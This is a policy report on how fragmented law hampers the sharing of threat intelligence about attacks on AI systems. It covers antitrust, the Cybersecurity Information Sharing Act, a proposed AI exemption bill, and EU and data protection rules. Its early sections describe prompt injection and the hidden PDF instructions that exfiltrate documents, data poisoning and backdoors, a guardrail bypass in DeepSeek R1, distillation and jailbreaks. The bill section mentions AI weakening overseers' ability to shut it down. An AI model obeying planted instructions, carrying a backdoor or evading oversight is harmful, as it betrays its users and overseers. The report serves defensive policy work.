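# Fragmented governance and the sharing of knowledge about adversarial AI risks

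## What knowledge about attacks on AI needs to be shared, and who holds it

Adversarial AI risk is the risk that someone deliberately attacks, manipulates, steals or misuses an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In ordinary computer security, defenders deal with comparable risks partly by exchanging threat intelligence, which is processed information about attackers, their methods and their traces. The aim is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) borrow from the security specialist Tony Sager in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

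Organisations still share knowledge about attacks on AI systems unevenly. A few companies, agencies and institutes hold much of this knowledge, and they work under different laws. Governance fragmentation is the division of authority over one problem among countries, sectors and agencies whose rules differ or conflict. Many of these rules protect something valuable, such as patients' privacy or competition between companies, but they can also stop a warning from reaching an organisation that needs it.

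### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the terms in use. The team came from NIST, a university, the technology company Cisco, and the US and UK government institutes that test advanced AI.

Prompt injection works because an application gives a language model its designer's instructions and the material to be processed as a single text. An attacker who can add words to that text can make the model follow them. The attacker may be the user, or may plant the words in a web page, email or file for someone else's AI system to read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

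Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data to make the finished model misbehave in a way they choose. Very few examples can be enough. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents gave models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. It also describes a real case from 2025. A security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" left malicious text in public code repositories, the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained it on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

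An evasion attack alters a model's input when the model is used, without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made vision systems mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes.

In model extraction, an attacker with ordinary access queries a model and uses the answers to reconstruct details of its architecture or parameters. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can serve a similar end, and it counts as adversarial when done covertly and against the owner's terms. Attackers can also steal the learned parameters themselves, called weights, through a network intrusion or a corrupt employee. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars.

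Attackers misuse a deployed model by using it for a harmful purpose, which doesn't require a break-in. They often start with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the restrictions the model's owner has set.

These attacks leave evidence in different places. A developer can notice suspicious queries from a group of similar accounts. An instruction hidden in an invoice may show up only in the logs of the company that processes the invoice. Poisoned data may go undetected for a long time because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, it ends up inside the model's learned behaviour, where security tools can't flag it as they would a changed line of code.

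### Five kinds of knowledge

Johnson and colleagues sort threat information into indicators, descriptions of attackers' behaviour, security alerts, intelligence reports and recommended tool configurations. Alerts and reports are forms of publication that can carry almost any content, so sorting by content is more useful for deciding who may share what.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Sensitivity | Reuse by others |
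|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | A network address, an account pattern or a hashed prompt from one attack | Medium: they can point to a person or show what a defender is able to see | Short-lived, since attackers change addresses and wording |
| Descriptions of attack techniques | How hidden text in a file takes over an office assistant | High while no defence exists | High: a technique may work on several companies' models |
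| Incident and near-miss reports | What happened, how staff noticed, what they did | High for whoever files the report | Medium: the lesson carries over better than the details |
| Test results | Which attacks got through one version of a model | High until the developer fixes the weakness | High for users of that version, low for others |
| Defensive methods | A filter, a test or a response procedure | Low for the general idea, high for exact settings | Potentially high, but uncertain against new attacks |

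In ordinary security, an indicator is often exact. A file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, in practice matches only that file, so a security tool can act on a match automatically. Hashes work poorly for prompts, because an attacker can reword a prompt endlessly and every wording has a new hash. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review from the Polish research arm of the telecoms company Orange, conclude that AI needs new types of indicators. They also discuss ways to measure how closely a new artefact resembles one already on record. Such comparisons make sharing harder, because they usually need more of the original content than a hash reveals, and that content may include a customer's words.

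A description of an attack technique stays useful for longer than the indicators do. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 works on AI governance, lists as a standard method developing an attack on one model and then using it on another whose internals the attacker cannot see. A precise description therefore helps a defender at a second company a good deal, but it also helps a second attacker, which is a reason to hold back some detail until a defence is ready.

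Incident reports can damage the reputation of those who file them, and some organisations will contribute only anonymously. Johnson and colleagues note that recipients have less confidence in an unknown source and cannot tell whether two anonymous reports confirm each other or come from the same place. Near misses are easier to admit because the attack failed or staff caught it in time. Gekker and colleagues want companies to share those as well.

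Johnson and colleagues do not list test results separately, but for AI these may be the most valuable items to share. A model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote and others can inspect, so testers often have to try an attack to find out whether it works. Red teaming, which is authorised testing that imitates an attacker, produces such results. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise red-teaming exercises at AI companies and classify the results so that adversaries cannot use them to plan attacks. Participating companies would receive anonymised lessons.

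Whether a defensive method can be shared safely depends on how much detail is disclosed. Vassilev and colleagues describe mitigations in a public document, but disclosing a filter's exact settings could help attackers evade it. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack, set in 2028, in which foreign operatives work out what a developer's data filter lets through and then flood public code repositories with such material. Jiang and colleagues find that defences optimised for fixed attacks often degrade against adaptive or unfamiliar ones, so a recipient has to test a shared filter on its own system before relying on it.

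### Who holds it

According to Gekker and colleagues, a few frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) hold much of the most security-critical knowledge. They see the queries sent to their models, run tests before release and know what their filters catch.

Intelligence and security agencies know different things from AI developers, as Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for a two-way exchange in the United States illustrates. Agencies would supply profiles of attackers, analysis linking attack patterns to particular adversaries, details of unpublished software flaws that affect AI development, and alerts about operations in progress. Developers would supply incident reports, technical details of new attacks, and early signs of coordinated campaigns. Neither side can easily produce the other's information. For example, a developer may see that hundreds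 of accounts behave alike but not know who runs them, and an agency that knows the group may never have seen one of its prompts.

Banks, hospitals and software firms that build on someone else's model also hold the logs where an indirect injection appears, and they know what damage followed. Government AI security institutes, such as the UK's, hold the results of their own tests. Independent researchers also find attacks, as in the DeepSeek case.

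Some developers have promised to share what they know about attacks. Amazon's safety framework commits it to sharing threat patterns and indicators, and where appropriate responses and mitigations, through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 75 percent on sharing with peers and governments. That score rates the written commitment and doesn't measure how much Amazon has shared.

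Little information about attacks on AI is public. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in the open AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but it collects harms of every sort, including a fatal accident with an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Contributors are inconsistent in filling in its optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, so a security team that wants only the deliberate attacks would have to read through the entries to find them.

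### Six steps from a discovery to a defence

To help protect others from an attack it has detected, an organisation has to get legal clearance to discuss it, remove sensitive details and share the rest. The recipients then have to interpret the warning and apply it.

In a hypothetical case, a US developer sells access to a language model. Its security staff find that when the model works as an office assistant, a sentence hidden in a PDF makes it send copies of other documents to an outside address. A bank in Germany uses this model to sort loan applications. A hospital in Kenya uses an assistant from a different supplier to read referral letters, and the same sentence works on that assistant too.

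1. Detect. The developer's staff can find the attack only if they may look at customers' traffic. Data protection law and confidentiality clauses can limit which prompts the developer keeps, for how long, and who reads them. If its contract with the bank rules out stored logs, the bank may be the only one able to see the attack.

2. Obtain legal clearance. The developer's lawyers ask whether an exchange with rivals could break competition law, whether a warning admits a fault for which customers might sue, and whether some contract forbids it. The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) to ease some of these worries. Johnson and colleagues accept such limits where they answer a legitimate concern, and warn that arbitrary ones make the information less useful and less timely.

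3. Remove sensitive details. The captured file contains a loan applicant's name and income, which brings in data protection law. The developer also wants to conceal how it has configured its model, a trade secret. If an intelligence agency has added the attacker's identity, secrecy law may forbid the developer to repeat it. Someone who cuts too much leaves the bank without the sentence it should be searching for.

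4. Transmit. Export controls on technical information can stop the message at a border, and so can data localisation, meaning a legal requirement to keep certain data inside a country or a limit on sending it abroad. Originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without its supplier's consent, can stop it one stage later. Classified material is harder still, because many companies employ people who are not US citizens and, as Johnson and colleagues point out, cannot hold a US security clearance. The bank is at least a customer, and it may belong to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that distributes such warnings within an industry. The hospital has no tie to the developer. Even if every law allowed the warning, nobody at the developer would know whom to call.

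5. Interpret. The bank's staff have to work out whether the warning concerns their own system, and that takes knowledge of both machine learning and security, a combination that Gekker and colleagues call limited and unevenly distributed. Rules come in through their definitions. One authority may treat the event as a security incident, another as a breach of personal data, and the bank needs to know which before it can decide what it must do. The hospital may have nobody who can judge the warning at all.

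6. Apply. The developer can change its own model for all its customers at once, but that does nothing for the hospital. Financial rules may require the bank to test and document a change before it alters a system that handles credit. The hospital's contract may forbid it to touch the assistant, and if the assistant counts as a medical device, its supplier may need fresh approval for the change.

Rules can block any of these steps, but so can other obstacles. The hospital misses the warning because it lacks a contact, and it might not have been able to use the warning anyway. Johnson and colleagues list legal limits and classification as obstacles, along with incompatible data formats and problems with trust, equipment and training. They add that outside information is valuable only to the extent that an organisation is equipped to act on it.

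### Three lines of fragmentation

In the invented case, authority is divided between countries, between sectors, and between agencies within a single state. American law governs what the developer may send, while German and Kenyan law govern what the recipients may do with it and whom they must tell. Financial supervisors oversee the bank and health authorities oversee the hospital, and the developer may answer to neither, although the same hidden sentence threatens systems in all three places. Within one state, a cybersecurity agency, a data protection authority and a sector supervisor may each be responsible for part of the same event.

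The White House's AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats that would involve three government offices. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, in collaboration with an institute in the Department of Commerce and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan covers critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leaves out the companies that develop frontier models, so it would also keep a division between sectors.

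Jiang and colleagues name fragmented regulation as one of three systemic challenges for AI governance, because it produces inconsistent oversight and enforcement. Their claim rests on a reading of the literature about AI regulation as a whole, and it does not show how many warnings fail to reach the people who need them. Some divisions of authority are also useful. A data protection authority that is independent of the intelligence services can protect the people whose words appear in the logs, while a single authority with power over everything would have less reason to weigh their interests. Fragmentation does harm when two sets of rules make conflicting demands, or when each authority assumes the problem is another's responsibility.

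### How experts rank the problem

People who work on AI security regard the lack of sharing as one of the field's largest problems. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues at the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations, drew on more than 20 experts. Five gave scoping interviews. Fourteen, half of them from industry, scored possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven more estimated the effort each would take. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

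Those two ranks belong to different projects, which the team merged afterwards. Second place in importance went to intelligence sharing by the government with AI developers. Sixth place in cost-effectiveness comes from a more modest job, writing recommendations on how to share reports of AI security incidents. The third component, an organisation for sharing across industry and government, ranked seventh in importance and did much worse on cost-effectiveness: 0.08, against 0.59 for the reporting recommendations. The team calculated this score as

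cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)),

so a low figure can mean a hard project, a crowded field or both. In Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the company itself remarks that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to execute.

The exact ranks deserve little weight. Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the team converted those scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. With 14 raters, one person lowering a score from 5 to 4 would reduce a project's average by more than six points, which would have been enough to drop the second-ranked project to fifth or lower. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that recruiting through professional networks may have introduced bias.

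The authors also disclose commercial interests. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The disclosure lists recommendations that could enlarge these companies' markets, including red teaming standards and audit protocols. Information sharing is not on that list, and RAND's independent reviewers had the disclosure when they checked the paper, so the conflict matters less here than for the paper's advice on audits.

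Gekker and colleagues argue that general cybersecurity channels do not suit AI because they have no consistent way to collect AI-specific incidents, remove the sensitive details and distribute the rest among competing developers and the organisations that use their models. A failure that one company discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. Knowledge is also concentrated in a few companies, which makes this worse because few norms govern how they share it with each other or with their customers. Sharing also needs to be fast, since a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months as models and their uses change. The Frontier Model Forum fills part of the gap, but Gekker and colleagues find that it falls short on participation, depth on security and structured operational exchange.

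This diagnosis is informed opinion. The workshop scored the projects, and individual specialists then wrote the explanations, partly from their own experience. They don't count the attacks that succeeded a second time because nobody had passed on a warning. Concentration may also help, because a handful of developers can agree on procedures more easily than thousands of banks and hospitals could. But those developers compete with one another, and Gekker and colleagues want researchers to address barriers that include antitrust concerns, liability and contract terms.

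## Competition law and liability for companies that share

A developer that wants to warn a rival about an attack has to consider competition law, or antitrust law in the US. The central US rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

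A developer that sends a rival the text of a malicious prompt is unlikely to break this rule, because the prompt reveals nothing about prices or business plans. An agreement to hold back a product is riskier, because companies that jointly restrict output can drive up prices, and courts therefore regard such a pact as a classic violation. Felstead gives the example of several developers agreeing to halt work on a type of model once it shows dangerous capabilities, and to resume when they have adequate safeguards. An agreement among developers to refuse service to a suspected attacker could look like a group boycott, which courts have also sometimes treated as illegal per se.

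A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' opinions, thinks the case arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

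Companies also have to worry about private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later four of the companies' subscribers sued, alleging an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The suit is about a slowdown, and a warning about an attack would give plaintiffs much weaker grounds to sue, but company lawyers will still notice how quickly this suit was filed.

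In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. The guidelines, issued in 2000, explained how the agencies would analyse a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies offered no replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained about this when the agencies later asked the public whether to write new guidelines. The old guidelines did not mention AI or bind the courts, so withdrawing them removed some reassurance but did not change the law.

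Companies can ask the government for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that joint research ventures can face, but it suits formal projects better than a quick call between two security teams, and it excludes agreements that restrict output. Just Security also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that in-house lawyers would block significant cooperation between ordinary employees without guidance or a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. Miller, a practising lawyer, is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and thinks existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work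 than the debate suggests.

### The distillation campaigns

Adversarial distillation shows the harm this caution can do, because the same attackers target several rivals. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information that, taken together, revealed industrial-scale distillation by Chinese labs. According to Just Security, the labs used deception to access the US models and released the resulting copies for anyone to download. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing its Kimi K3.

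A fact sheet from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, reports that Anthropic's case involved roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or around 670 exchanges per account. A busy legitimate customer could make as many, so the campaign was probably easier to see across many accounts than within any one.

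The copies can be more dangerous than the originals. A copy lacks the filters and monitors that a developer runs around its own model, and anyone who downloads a model can cheaply train away its refusals. The copies also arrive sooner than they used to. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were catching up with closed ones in cyber capabilities. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind, and by the middle of 2026 only 4 to 7. Neither estimate separates the effect of distillation from the progress the labs would have made anyway.

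The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed four kinds of indicator that companies could pool: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. When one developer closes a group of accounts, the operators can open new ones at a competitor, and a reused payment card or network address would help that competitor recognise them. Behavioural patterns are harder to change, because hundreds of accounts that work through the same kind of task at the same hours will still do so from a new address. Rewording a prompt can defeat hash matching, but hashed prompts would still catch an operator who runs one scripted list of questions against several companies' models.

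Meserole testified that this information "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors", but that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Identifying distillation mostly involves exchanging facts, but countering it could mean agreeing on which customers to refuse or how to restrict a new model's release. Those agreements carry much more legal risk, and they may also matter most. Just Security argues that a single company gains little by limiting access to its newest model if the same attackers can use a competitor's comparable model.

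Meserole's testimony is good evidence of what the companies' lawyers permit, but weaker evidence of what a court would forbid. He also speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption. Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

### The 2015 Sharing Act

Ordinary cybersecurity had the same problem a decade earlier. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share threat information, especially with competitors, because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. That April, the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But the statement only described how the two agencies intended to enforce federal law, so it could not stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. Congress passed the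 2015 Sharing Act 20 months after the statement.

The act lets private companies share information about identifying and defending against cyber threats, both with each other and with the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out the protections:

- Companies face no antitrust liability for the sharing that the act authorises.
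- They also have protection from other lawsuits over that sharing, over monitoring their systems and over certain defensive measures.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to what they share.

In return, companies have to remove personal information. Participation is voluntary. The liability protection covers only the act of sharing, so a developer whose warning reveals a careless design could still face a customer's lawsuit over that design.

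Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to attacks on AI, which the act does not specifically address. Just Security says the act does not cover the current risks. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that its wording already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer an express provision. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, takes a similar view in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would "absolutely" add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

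Whether the act applies probably depends on the attack. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or its information. Theft of a model's weights easily fits this definition, and so does a prompt injection that makes an assistant leak documents. Distillation fits less clearly, because the attacker queries the model as any customer would, and the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The case for coverage is stronger if the attacker uses fraudulent accounts. A test result showing that an unreleased model could help someone to build a biological weapon fits the definition even less well, because no attack has taken place.

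The act has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025 after ten years, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions attached to spending bills. Reports differ on how many times it has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times (2026) gives two in the title of *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, while Matishak (2026) writes of "a handful" in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

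A long renewal of the law has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects partly to the work of the agency CISA, which under President Biden tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, replies that Paul is confusing the law with the agency. Peters is right that they are separate. The law protects companies that exchange threat data, while the amendment would govern officials' contacts with social media companies. But because the law keeps expiring, Paul can use its renewal as leverage. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work had restricted speech. The Trump administration says it did, but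 still wants the law renewed without conditions.

Several bills would extend the act to 2035. Peters has sponsored two, one of which would also retroactively protect companies for what they shared during the 2025 lapse. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, as Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Only the House version of that bill includes one. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to update it for AI.

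The latest extension expires on 11 December 2026. On 8 December House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend the act to 19 March 2027, but Congress had not yet passed it when Matishak reported. Paul is about to lose the chair because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. His expected successor, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored one of Peters's ten-year bills.

### A proposed exemption for AI threats

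On 23 July 2026, Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the Senate as S. 5105. Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. Both versions went to the judiciary committees, and PolicySoup's bill tracker lists them there (*S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026; *H.R. 9914 (119th)*, 2026).

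The bill would protect cooperation against six "covered" risks. Each is the potential for an AI system to do one of the following:

1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or of an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. The bill names theft, distillation and weaponisation, among other routes.
2. Substantially help someone to develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
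3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause a loss of control over it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health.
4. Substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
5. Improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
6. Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or that serves one of the four countries. Unauthorised access includes copying weights, systematic querying for distillation, and compromise through backdoors or manipulated data.

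This list is long, but it leaves out many ordinary attacks. Suppose criminals with no link to those countries had written the hidden sentence that leaks the German bank's documents. The leak would be serious for the bank's customers, but it would not obviously threaten national security or disable critical infrastructure. The developer would have to rely on the 2015 Sharing Act, if it was in force at the time.

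Two kinds of cooperation would be exempt from antitrust law. Under what can be called the sharing clause, companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with it. The purpose would still count as exclusive if an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. A company that receives information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it, which in practice would mean keeping it from the sales and product teams.

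The delay clause would let companies agree to postpone or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before acting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill does not require the department to approve the plan, and it sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay. The notice would stay confidential.

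The exemption would be an affirmative defence. Someone could still sue a company, which would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. Even companies that had proved their good faith could face an injunction if the government showed that their cooperation was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

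The sponsors' summaries make the limits sound broader than they are. Schiff's fact sheet lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as practices that stay illegal, and says that companies must notify the department before "any coordinated action". In the bill, the list of forbidden practices applies only to the sharing clause, and the notice requirement applies only to the delay clause. The express ban would therefore not cover a price-fixing deal presented as a safety delay, though the deal would still fail the exclusive-purpose test.

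Unlike the 2015 Sharing Act, the bill deals only with antitrust law. It does not protect companies from customers who sue over a breach of contract or confidentiality.

### Three test cases

In the first case, a developer closes several thousand accounts and wants to send a competitor the accounts' network addresses and hashes of their prompts. The sharing clause is meant for this kind of exchange, and the information has little commercial value. But the developer may not know who ran the accounts, and a private Chinese lab does not automatically count as an entity that China owns, controls or directs. Because the bill defines a risk in terms of potential, a reasonable suspicion might be enough, but the bill does not specify how strong the suspicion has to be.

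The competitor could then decide for itself to block the same accounts. If the two companies agreed in advance to refuse those customers, a plaintiff could call the agreement a boycott, which the sharing clause does not permit. The companies might fit the agreement under the delay clause as a limit on the "use" of AI, with notice to the government. So the bill would clearly allow companies to discuss how to identify distillation, but it is less clear how much it would help them discuss how to counter it.

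The bill's protection would be less certain for a joint delay. Three developers with new models that are unusually good at finding software flaws might agree to restrict them to trusted partners for 60 days. Under present law, this resembles an agreement to restrict output. Under the bill, they could notify the Justice Department and go ahead, but if a customer sued, they would have to show that commercial motives played no more than an insubstantial part. That could be difficult if one of the three was behind schedule and needed the 60 days anyway. The government could also seek an injunction on the ground that the delay kept a useful tool from the people who repair those flaws. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the plan even after the bill became law.

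The bill's antitrust exemption would probably also apply if the developer warned a private AI developer in France. The text does not require participants to be American, although the title of the Banks press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), suggests otherwise. The bill takes the term "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Sharing Act, whose definition includes companies in general but excludes foreign powers, so a company under a foreign government's control might not qualify. The exemption would protect both companies only against American antitrust law. French and EU competition law would still apply, as would any US export controls on the technical details.

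### Could the exemption shelter a cartel?

Competitors that meet to discuss threats can also learn when the others plan to release a product, and slow their own spending accordingly. They could agree on a testing period that only established companies, not start-ups, can afford. One expert in the Chamber of Commerce's collection recalls "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

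Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has the same worry. In September 2026 he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because together these would protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He had earlier voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration, so he may object less to official guidance than to exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

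Just Security replies that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, citing the burden of proof, internal controls, advance notice and injunctions. Its authors have a stake in the answer because they developed a legislative proposal on this subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. Google, which the bill would protect, also supports it.

The bill's safeguards look adequate for information sharing. It expressly excludes exchanges of price or cost information, and hashed prompts would be of little use to a cartel. The safeguards are weaker for joint delays, since start-ups and customers would not see the confidential notices and would depend on the Justice Department to spot an abuse. Most of the criticism is also about slowdowns. Ferguson was responding to calls for a coordinated slower pace, and the Chamber of Commerce had asked its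 experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Congress could pass the sharing clause alone, which would meet most of these objections and still help with the simplest form of cooperation against distillation.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than an exemption, but it would leave companies open to private lawsuits, as the 2014 statement did. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by the time Just Security's article appeared.

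### Permission from a single state

In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that a state government can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law, so Congress would not need to act. The argument relies on the state-action doctrine, under which federal antitrust law does not override a state's own decision to replace competition with regulation. The Supreme Court applies the doctrine to private companies only when the state has clearly stated its policy and actively supervises their conduct.

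The supervision requirement is hard to meet. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity* discusses a California law that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, and argues that federal law overrides it because California declared private coordination immune without really regulating it. A state that wanted to protect AI developers would therefore need officials who could review the companies' agreements and reject them. That might work for a planned delay, but it is poorly suited to a warning that has to go out the same afternoon, unless the state supervised the rules of a standing exchange instead of each message. Few states are likely to have staff who can judge whether a distillation threat justifies a joint restriction. Even a well-run state scheme would not bind courts in Germany or France.

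### Sharing under EU law

The European Union expressly permits sharing but does not exempt it from competition law, which broadly resembles the American rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect, except those whose benefits meet certain conditions. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for this exception.

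Article 29 of NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, obliges member states to ensure that the organisations the directive covers can voluntarily exchange information about threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attack techniques and indicators, provided that the exchange serves to prevent or handle incidents or to raise the level of security. Other organisations may take part where relevant, so an AI developer could join even if the directive did not otherwise apply to it. Organisations that the directive covers must tell their national authority when they join. According to the directive's preamble, these arrangements should comply with competition and data protection law.

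The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation for the financial sector, has a similar provision in Article 45. Banks and other financial entities may exchange threat intelligence within trusted communities, under rules of conduct that protect business confidentiality and personal data and follow guidelines on competition policy. The German bank that received the malicious PDF could therefore warn other banks. The American developer whose model the bank uses is not a financial entity, but the members of a sharing arrangement can specify how technology suppliers take part.

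Neither article mentions distillation, and both concern the security of network and information systems, so the argument over whether distillation counts as a cyber threat could arise in Europe too. A company that relied on them would have evidence that legislators regard this kind of exchange as legitimate, which should help if a competition authority questioned the exchange, but it would not have the defence that the American bill offers. However, neither article has an expiry date. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state has to write Article 29 into its own law, and a group with members in several countries may have to follow several versions.

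## Data protection and localisation rules for threat data

NIS2 and DORA let companies exchange threat intelligence, but companies must still comply with data protection law, and threat intelligence contains a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2023), in *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures*, point out that this definition covers data that security staff use every day, such as network addresses, device identifiers, usernames and login records.

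A network address can identify someone because an internet provider knows which customer was using it. In *Breyer* (2016) the EU Court of Justice held that such an address is personal data for a website operator who can legally find out the customer's name, for example by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. Attackers often work through a stolen account or a hijacked home router, so a list of "malicious" addresses can include those of people who have done nothing wrong.

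Threat data from AI services also includes prompts and chat logs, which usually reveal much more about people than a firewall record does. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, and AI office assistants read files about third parties who never consented to this.

### One packet from France to the United States

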